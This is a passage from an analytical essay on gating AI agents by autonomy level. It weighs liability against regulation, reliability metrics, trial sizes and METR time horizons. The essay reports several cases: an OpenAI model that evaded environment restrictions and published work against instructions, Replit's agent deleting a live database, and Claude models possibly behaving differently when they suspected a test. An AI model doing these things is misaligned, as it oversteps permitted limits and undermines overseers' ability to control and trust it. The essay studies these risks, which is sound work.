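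OpenAI has come closest to using an outside certifier in a pilot that began in November. Four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Feng and colleagues had named METR as a possible issuer of autonomy certificates, but these assessments cover OpenAI's models and controls and do not set a maximum autonomy level for the agents that customers build with those models.

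## The views that reject gating by levels

Some AI companies, economists and legal scholars object that gates delay useful agents, and think experience or lawsuits would make agents safer at lower cost. Other critics object that gates permit too much, either because they let agents earn full autonomy or because AI companies set the standards themselves.

### Learning through deployment

OpenAI once held back its model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected transformative AI to arrive in a single leap that it could only practice for. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It therefore thinks that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

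If OpenAI is right, a gate can prevent developers from collecting the evidence they need to pass it. Fraudsters have no reason to look for stories that fool the airline's refund agent while it works in shadow mode and pays nobody, but they will start looking once it pays real money.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case that supports this argument. Some of the company's staff had begun to use a model built to work alone for long periods, and it behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed. It got around restrictions on its environment and published work outside the company against its instructions. It also pursued outcomes that nobody would have approved, through steps that each looked acceptable. A refund agent with a $200 limit might similarly pay a $600 refund in three parts, and a test that scores one payment at a time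 would miss this.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. It judged everything they missed to be low in severity and restored limited access.

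Supporters of gates can accept all of this, because OpenAI's account closely resembles staged approval. A small group used the model under supervision. When the model failed, the company withdrew it and required new evidence before allowing it back. OpenAI itself recommends limited, monitored use before access expands. The episode therefore supports learning from use, but not starting with wide use. Even the limited trial had effects that OpenAI could not reverse, because outsiders had copied the published work before the company withdrew it.

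Small trials can still miss rare harm, as the first stage of Utah's acne pilot might. If the refund agent makes a disastrous mistake in one claim out of 10,000, the airline would need to process about 30,000 claims for a 95% chance of seeing it. The airline can work up to that number in steps, with a daily spending limit to contain the loss if the mistake occurs, but it will still learn some things only from wide use.

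The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's first statement inclines it to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A gate instead puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to widen an agent's scope.

### The cost of delay

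While an agent waits for permission, people keep doing its job, and they make mistakes too. Suppose 10,000 valid illness claims arrive during the airline's three-month shadow stage. If employees refuse 6% of them and the agent would have refused only 3%, the delay denies refunds to 300 more customers. People would notice 300 mistakes by the agent, but they probably won't blame the airline's gate for these refusals.

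Economists have estimated this kind of loss for drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug makers fees, which paid for more reviewers and faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients' earlier access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that makers later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years, so the estimated gain was at least two and a half times the loss.

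Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited 34% (about 7.2 months) longer than those that followed. A delay of that length added an estimated 7% or more to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, which fits the idea that they can least afford the wait.

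The cost of testing also burdens small firms. If an airline spends $100,000 testing an agent that handles two million claims, the testing costs five cents a claim. For an airline with 20,000 claims, it costs $5. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, similarly thinks that differing state liability rules would disadvantage smaller AI developers. Strict rules can also suppress a whole technology. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, blames the rules that the United States tightened in 1974 for almost entirely stifling nuclear energy, although nuclear power has proved far safer than coal or gas.

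These costs are serious, but the drug study compares faster review with slower review and doesn't examine what happens without review. The FDA saved time by hiring people to read the evidence it still required. Stern also found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was, and that they fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. This suggests that an agency could reduce delay by announcing its pass marks early, which would help small firms in particular.

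The comparison with drugs also overstates how much users lose when an agent is gated. A drug awaiting approval treats almost nobody outside a trial, but a refund agent awaiting L5 can already work at L2 or L4, so its customers get much of the benefit. The airline also does not know in advance that its agent would wrongly refuse only 3% of valid claims. If the true figure were 9%, skipping the shadow stage would deny refunds to 300 more customers instead of 300 fewer. The argument from delay is strongest where human involvement takes away most of an agent's value, as in a system that must react within a second, and where people are already doing the job badly.

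### Liability in place of permission

Another approach is to let companies deploy agents as they like and make them pay for any harm. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that approval systems like the FDA's depend on regulators telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is hard when experts disagree so widely about AI. Courts can wait to judge until somebody is hurt. Approval also gives a company little reason to keep improving a product once it has passed, while the threat of damages lasts as long as the product is in use.

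Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under the more common rule of negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In one of Weil's examples, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence, which the user could not have known. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to show that the developer neglected a specific precaution, and there may not have been one. Weil helped design a bill there that would make the developer pay if the user and any company that modified the model were blameless.

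*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identified four considerations that determine whether society should rely on lawsuits or on rules made in advance. The table applies them to the refund agent and to an agent that could cause a disaster.

| Consideration | Favors liability when | Refund agent | Agent that could cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risks better than officials do | The airline knows its own policy and customers best | The developer knows most, but may prefer not to look |
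| Ability to pay | Companies can afford the damages | The airline can | The damage may exceed everything the developer owns |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims are likely to sue | Few people sue over a few hundred dollars | Victims will want to sue, but may be unable to prove the cause |
| Administrative cost | Occasional lawsuits cost less than checking everyone | Reviewing every small update would be wasteful | There are few such agents, and reviews cost little beside the harm |

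Liability seems to suit the refund agent in most respects. Invalid refunds cost the airline its own money, so it already has a reason to prevent them. Liability protects customers less well when the agent refuses their valid claims. If only one in 20 of them sues over a $400 refund, the airline pays for a twentieth of the harm. A court could in theory correct this by awarding $8,000 to each customer who sues, but a cheap test of how often the agent refuses valid claims would be simpler.

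Some companies that sell agents are less able to pay damages than an airline is. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) observes that AI legal services often come from young companies with little money, which also use their contracts to limit their liability. A client who sues has to show what went wrong inside a system that the provider understands far better, which requires expert witnesses and expensive access to the provider's records.

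The problem is greatest for disasters. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between three safety programs. The last two columns below add the cost of each program to the expected loss. Society's expected loss is the chance of the disaster multiplied by $200 billion, while the developer's is the same chance multiplied by $5 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has.

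| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive program, but a developer facing strict liability does best with the basic one. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule partly for this reason, since a careful developer might then owe nothing. With these numbers, such a rule could lead the developer to choose the advanced program, but not the comprehensive one. The basic program costs it $60 million in all, so it would pay $50 million for the advanced program if that were sure to protect it in court, but it would not pay $200 million for the comprehensive one. It would choose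 the comprehensive program only if it were required to in advance or made to bear more of the risk.

One of Weil's two proposals for making developers bear that risk is to award punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an agent that runs a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If a jury finds that deploying the agent also carried a 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, that would give each a further $20 million. Weil acknowledges that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for such awards and resist large multiples of the actual harm. The jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%, although it would have seen how the agent failed. The method does nothing if the catastrophe comes without a near miss.

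Weil's other proposal is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that companies have no reason to insure against damages they could never pay, but that a legal requirement turns the distant loss into a premium due now. Studies of environmental damage suggest that such requirements can help. But insurance can make companies careless if the insurer pays regardless of how they behave. *Acting with AI* (2026) therefore proposes that liability depend partly on whether companies verified the limits on their agents.

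Under Weil's scheme, a developer could deploy a system only if it convinced an insurer that the system was safe enough or raised the money to insure itself. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation. It is a gate, with an insurer in place of a regulator or certifier. The airline's agent would pass easily, but the developer in Ramakrishnan's example might find nobody willing to cover $200 billion.

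Liability can also reduce the evidence that everyone else needs, because a developer that investigates a danger and records its findings may be supplying documents for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for advanced AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for relying on liability, since detailed regulation might be premature. Two years later, with highly dangerous capabilities emerging, Ramakrishnan concluded that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent parties checking that they do.

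Economic theory supports combining regulation with liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) describes a setting in which regulators know too little about the risks, while companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Using both methods is then generally better than using either alone. For agents, this would mean gating the uses that could cause great harm and applying liability to every use, including uses by agents that have passed a gate.

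### Refusing the top level

Some critics would keep the levels but rule out the highest one. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed agent products and research and considered how more autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They found that risks to people grow as users give up control, and saw "no clear benefit" in giving up all of it. If they are right, a ladder of levels is misleading because it makes full autonomy look like an achievement, when nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

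"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" sets out five levels of autonomy, based on how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it selects tools, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond the limits that people set. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block dangerous actions in advance. At the fifth, the agent can create dangers they did not foresee.

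Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of human control with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews hurried to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the argument that artificial general intelligence could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and reply that it should still be under some human control.

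Mitchell and colleagues' top level, the fifth, differs from Feng and colleagues' L5. The refund agent can run at L5 with three fixed tools, which would put it no higher than Mitchell and colleagues' fourth level. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to their fifth, even if a user approves each command. Whether it belongs there depends on how well its restrictions hold.

Mitchell and colleagues' finding of no clear benefit is the weakest part of their argument. They say in their own review that greater autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, and they did not measure how often agents at different levels cause harm. Their concern about control has held up better, because OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions without anyone deciding to give it more freedom. An agent could reach the forbidden level in the same way.

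A gating scheme can accommodate this objection. Under the rule *m* ≥ *r*(*h*, *a*), a regulator could set the requirement for the top level too high for any evidence to meet, much as Zhang and Zhang propose a ceiling that good performance cannot raise. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend that the industry adopt agent levels, together with reliable ways to override agents and verify that they stay within their limits.

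### Safety terms without safety thresholds

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to who sets the standards. They argue that AI companies have borrowed the language of safety engineering while weakening the standards behind it. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, and write mainly about military and other safety-critical uses.

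Traditionally, a society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for 0.1. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which are acceptable.

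A safety case is an argument that a particular system meets an existing limit, so it should come after the limit is set. Khlaaf and West complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set that limit. They also criticize companies for offering general tests of a model's abilities as evidence of safety. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design for particular conditions and have no test for vehicles in general.

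Their criticism applies to several of the gates proposed for agents, such as Tuan and Sanyal's certificate, which has an illustrative pass mark of 95%. Safety engineers grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. Of the four grades that Khlaaf and West list, the lowest allows failures in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest allows at most one failure in 10,000. If every failed test were dangerous, an agent that scored exactly 95% would have a dangerous failure rate of 5%, which is within the lowest grade.

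Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as the standard for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This would rule out a gate like the airline's replay stage, which lets the agent disagree with past decisions as often as human auditors do. The human comparison is reasonable for refunds, since a mistake costs money that the airline can repay. It would be much less convincing for an agent that selects military targets, because a fault could repeat the same error across many strikes before anyone noticed.

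Companies could reply that older methods were not designed for general-purpose models, which have no complete specification to check against. Khlaaf and West would answer that a system nobody can assess for a dangerous job should not be doing it. They are less convincing when they treat the industry's concern with dangerous capabilities as largely speculative, because OpenAI's findings about Astra's hacking skills have made that position hard to defend.

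Khlaaf and West oppose the gates that AI companies write for themselves, but they support stricter ones. They want civil society, legislatures and courts to agree on acceptable risks through public deliberation, which they admit can take years or decades. Companies are deploying agents much faster than that. In the meantime, Khlaaf and West would hold military and other safety-critical AI to the thresholds that already apply in those fields, which many current systems would fail.

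## Whether an agent's maturity can be measured

Khlaaf and West would hold safety-critical AI to existing thresholds, such as one dangerous failure in 10,000 uses. Applying such a threshold requires measuring how often an agent fails. Every other gating scheme also depends on measurement, since the rule *m* ≥ *r*(*h*, *a*) can't be applied without a value for the maturity *m*. Researchers can measure a good deal about how an agent behaves on a fixed set of tasks, but rare failures are much harder to measure, and good test results may not hold for real work or for the next version of the model.

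### Reliability and accuracy

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton explain why nobody can yet calculate this for an AI agent. What counts as a failure is often unclear, because an agent can get the right result while breaking a rule, such as by refunding the right customer without checking her identity. Nobody can list all the requests an agent will receive, and its operating conditions change whenever somebody updates the software around it.

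Rabanser and colleagues chose twelve metrics, in four categories that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

| Group | What the researchers measured | A refund agent that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and a similar cost | Pays one customer and refuses another with an identical claim |
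| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | Books the wrong day because the customer wrote "Fri AM" |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two | Is as sure of its wrong refunds as of its right ones |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the breaches could do | Refunds more than the customer paid |

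The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 GAIA questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps, and the airline part of τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded requests, with altered names and date formats, and with a 20% chance of a fault in each tool call. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model checked the records for broken rules.

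For consistency of results, let *p*ₜ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*. The score is an average over all *T* tasks:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest is also 90% accurate, but it scores 1.

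Suppose eight customers make the same claim. The agent with a 90% chance of success on every task decides all eight correctly only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The perfectly consistent agent decides all eight correctly for 90% of the kinds of claim. The airline can also find out which kinds that agent gets wrong and give those to an employee, which is impossible when the errors are random.

Five runs are too few to expose all of this inconsistency. The agent with a 90% chance would get all five runs right on 59% of the tasks, and each of those tasks would score 1 for consistency. Its measured consistency would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

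### Two years of small gains

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning.

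The results on confidence matter most for gating, because at L4 the airline depends on its agent to recognize when it needs an employee. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, estimate their overall success rate much better than older ones did, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling which tasks they will fail. On τ-bench, most models' confidence separated correct results from errors about as well as chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. If an airline told such an agent to refer every claim it was unsure about, the agent would refer many claims it had judged correctly and pay many it had misjudged.

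The newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average could hide catastrophic failures by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The study covers only two benchmarks, and the researchers used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each. Where they could, they chose the setting that makes a model's answers vary least, so agents may be less consistent in normal use. The AI judge may also have made mistakes. The researchers concede that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that consistency is not always desirable, since it would be a defect in a brainstorming tool.

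The airline half of the evidence is also thin, because only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks were usable. Other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the answer key. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' measured accuracy significantly. An airline that writes its own test claims should expect similar errors and have somebody check the answers before blaming the agent.

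Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have given warning of several real failures, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They matched the measures to the failures in hindsight and did not run them on the systems involved, so the claim is plausible but untested.

The researchers defend measuring reliability separately from capability because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that a perfect agent would not need separate measures, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent and can truthfully say that it is certain. Skeptics can object that a capable enough agent will be reliable as well, and this objection is strongest for simple, narrow jobs. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would score 0.96 for consistency, which leaves little to improve. But if it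 handled 100,000 claims a year, it would get about 1,000 wrong, and the airline would still want to know whether it could have picked them out beforehand.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

Small trials miss rare failures, and a short calculation shows how large a trial has to be. Suppose the agent handles *n* independent claims without a failure. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still believable at the 95% level is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

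(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 400 clean claims, the airline can be 95% confident only that the agent fails less than 0.75% of the time. The table shows what an airline that can check 100 claims a day would need to support stronger statements.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 a day |
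|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 82,000 years |

These numbers hold only if there are no failures. With one failure, the airline would need about 4,700 claims to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

The last row is the rate that aviation engineers set for catastrophic failures, though they count it per flight hour. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to reach three billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

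Littlewood and Strigini also showed how little engineers can infer about future failures from a clean record. If an engineer starts with no view about the failure rate and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 10,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 10,000 and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting another billion. Engineers who want to claim more need some other reason to trust the system, such as knowledge of how its developers wrote and checked it, which is the hardest kind of evidence to get for a language model.

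Even the modest rows of the table depend on assumptions that an airline could easily break:

- **The claims must be independent.** Three thousand rewordings of 100 claims are closer to 100 trials than to 3,000, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes.
- **They must resemble the claims the agent will get.** A clean month of ordinary claims says almost nothing about the week after a storm.
- **The airline must not keep trying until it passes.** Suppose it tests 20 versions of the agent, each of which really fails once in 1,000 claims. The chance that at least one version gets through 3,000 claims without a failure is 64%.
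- **Somebody must notice every failure.** If employees misjudge 1% of claims when they settle the correct answers, they cannot confirm that the agent fails on only 0.1%.

An airline can therefore hope to show by testing that its agent fails less than once in 1,000 claims, or perhaps less than once in 10,000. That is not nearly enough for an agent that could cause a disaster. It makes more sense to remove the agent's ability to cause the disaster, as the airline did with its daily limit on refunds, than to try to prove that it never will.

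### A certificate that estimates more from less

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to certify a low failure rate with fewer trials. They complain that laws such as the EU's AI Act require risky systems to be safe without saying how often a system may fail. Under their scheme, a public authority would first fix the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs for which it applies. A tester would then use a statistical method called RoMA to estimate whether the system stays within the limit. For a network that classifies images, this works as follows:

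1. The tester takes one image and makes many small random changes to it, all within a set size.
2. The network classifies each changed image. The tester records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and rescales them if they do not.
4. From the curve, the tester calculates the chance that a random change would push a wrong answer's confidence above a chosen limit.

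A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for a random selection of images in the same category and averages the results.

The tester can use the curve to estimate the rate of failures that never occurred in the test. Suppose 1,000 changed images produce no failure, and the limit lies four standard deviations above the average score. Using the zero-failure rule, the tester could only conclude that the rate is below about 1 in 330. A normal curve would put it at about 1 in 32,000. The extra precision depends entirely on assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond any score the tester has seen, which 1,000 samples cannot confirm.

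Some evidence suggests that the method works on small networks. Levy and Perl describe a comparison on collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, for which another program could calculate the exact failure rate. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact figures and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours and timed out after a day on slightly larger networks. However, an error of that size could matter more than the failure rate itself for a gate that has to rule out one failure in a million.

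Averaging over inputs can require a very large sample. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. By that formula, a tester who wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points above the estimate has to sample about 1.5 million inputs.

The scheme is harder still to apply to an agent. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal curve, and this can be a problem with language models, among other cases. RoMA can test a network without seeing inside it, but it needs the network's confidence in each possible answer. According to Rabanser and colleagues, companies that sell access to leading language models do not reveal these figures, so a tester could only ask the model how sure it is. The certificate also covers only random changes, such as a misspelling in an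 insurance claim, and not deliberate ones, such as an invented illness.

The more useful part of the proposal for gating is that the authority decides how much risk is acceptable and publishes the number before anyone tests the system, so a developer cannot choose a limit that its product already meets. This would partly satisfy Khlaaf and West, who want the public, not AI companies, to set the limits. The arrangement would work equally well with the plain zero-failure rule, which needs more trials but fewer assumptions.

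### What a time horizon leaves out

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then gives the tasks to agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original version showed horizons doubling every four months, and the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

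An agent fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so a rule that let it work alone on any shorter task would still allow frequent failures on tasks near that length. The failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the formula for consistency, it would score at least 0.67, whereas an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0. Users could have relied on GPT-5 for about a third of these tasks, but only if they had known which ones.

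METR also publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one, which would be more relevant to gating. A rough calculation shows how short it might be. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success depend on the logarithm of the task's length:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *β* (ln *H* − ln *t*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time the task takes, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. Then *β* is 0.86, and the curve gives a 99% horizon of about six minutes.

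The six-minute figure is only a rough estimate. METR explains that measuring such a horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape at that length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Increasing a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

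Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the benchmark had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's newer tasks are meant to help with this.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the human completion times used to calculate the horizons. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the average as exact. Allowing for a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The error therefore matters less for forecasting, which depends mostly on the trend, than for gating autonomy, which depends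 on the level itself. A regulator who set the pass mark at ten hours could not be sure whether an agent with a measured horizon of 12 hours had passed.

### From the test to the job

METR chooses self-contained tasks that a program can usually score, so that the comparison between people and agents is fair. Most jobs are messier. An employee knows about earlier conversations and unwritten habits, while METR's testers have about as much context as a freelancer on their first day. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

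The November report included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether an illness meets an insurer's definition is easier than either task, but it is more like them than like writing a program that either runs or crashes.

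AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, and these are less flattering than the benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the research jobs that its staff hand to coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. An OpenAI manager who knew only the 46% figure would trust the agents too little to monitor training runs and far too much to write complex inference code.

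Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that, at 80% success, benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact multiples are doubtful because the estimate converts one benchmark's scores into another's units, and because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The gap is large enough that it would probably remain with better data, though it might shrink.

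Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also tested six recent models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

These models are all newer and far more capable than those in the Princeton study. But the results only measure how often or how well the models succeed, not whether the same agent would give the same answer twice. It is therefore still unclear whether reliability has caught up since May 2026.

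Agents might also behave differently because they recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that newer Claude models misbehaved less in its tests than an earlier one, and also mentioned being in a test more often. The newer models may be better behaved, but they may also behave better when they suspect a test, in which case the results would overstate how safe they are in use. A model's remark about being in a test doesn't prove that the suspicion changed its behavior, so the institute's result is a reason for caution rather than evidence that the models were pretending.

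This gives the airline another reason to use the shadow stage, in which the agent judges real claims. An invented claim often looks invented because its story is tidy and the customer has no history. Real claims are harder to tell apart from live work because they come from it. The airline could also mix a few invented claims into the agent's normal work after launch and check whether it breaks the rules more often on those than it did in the benchmark. If it did so much more often, the earlier results would have been too optimistic, whatever the reason.

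### How long a result lasts

Lavin and colleagues would send a system back to an earlier level after any change to its parts. That would be excessive if a typical change barely altered an agent's behavior, and the evidence on this varies with the kind of change.

Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after minor changes to the requests' format. An airline that tidied the layout of its agent's instructions therefore could not assume that its old test results still applied.

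Superficial changes to tools seem less serious. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested performed almost as well when a database renamed its fields or formatted dates differently. The researchers caution that they did not test larger changes, such as moving to a new version of a booking system.

A new model usually improves average performance, but not every quality that a gate depends on. By Cotra's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5. On GAIA, however, some of the most recent models in the Princeton study were worse than their predecessors at telling their successes from their failures. If the airline upgraded to such a model, its agent would make fewer mistakes but might refer a smaller share of them to an employee.

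A result can also become outdated when the agent hasn't changed. The insurer may revise its terms, or fraudsters may learn which stories work. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals for this reason. Sometimes the original measurement was wrong. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its published horizons. Anyone who had used those figures to decide how much autonomy to allow an agent would have had to check their past decisions.

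Developers release new models faster than most gates can test them. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 in April 2026, less than five months after 4.5. The airline's shadow stage alone lasts three months, and the first two stages of Utah's acne pilot take at least 12 weeks. An airline that began its shadow stage the day Opus 4.5 came out would have finished with good evidence about a model Anthropic had already replaced.

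Laboratory tests are quicker but still take time. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day. In practice, the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether an agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR also cannot test every model. After an update to its results in May 2026, it still listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April, among the models it had not measured.

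Testing before release avoids some of the delay, but the version tested may differ from the one released. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, recorded its observations on September 23, and published them on November 9, the day Anthropic released the model. By then METR had finished a broader assessment that drew on much more information from inside Anthropic, and it referred readers to that instead.

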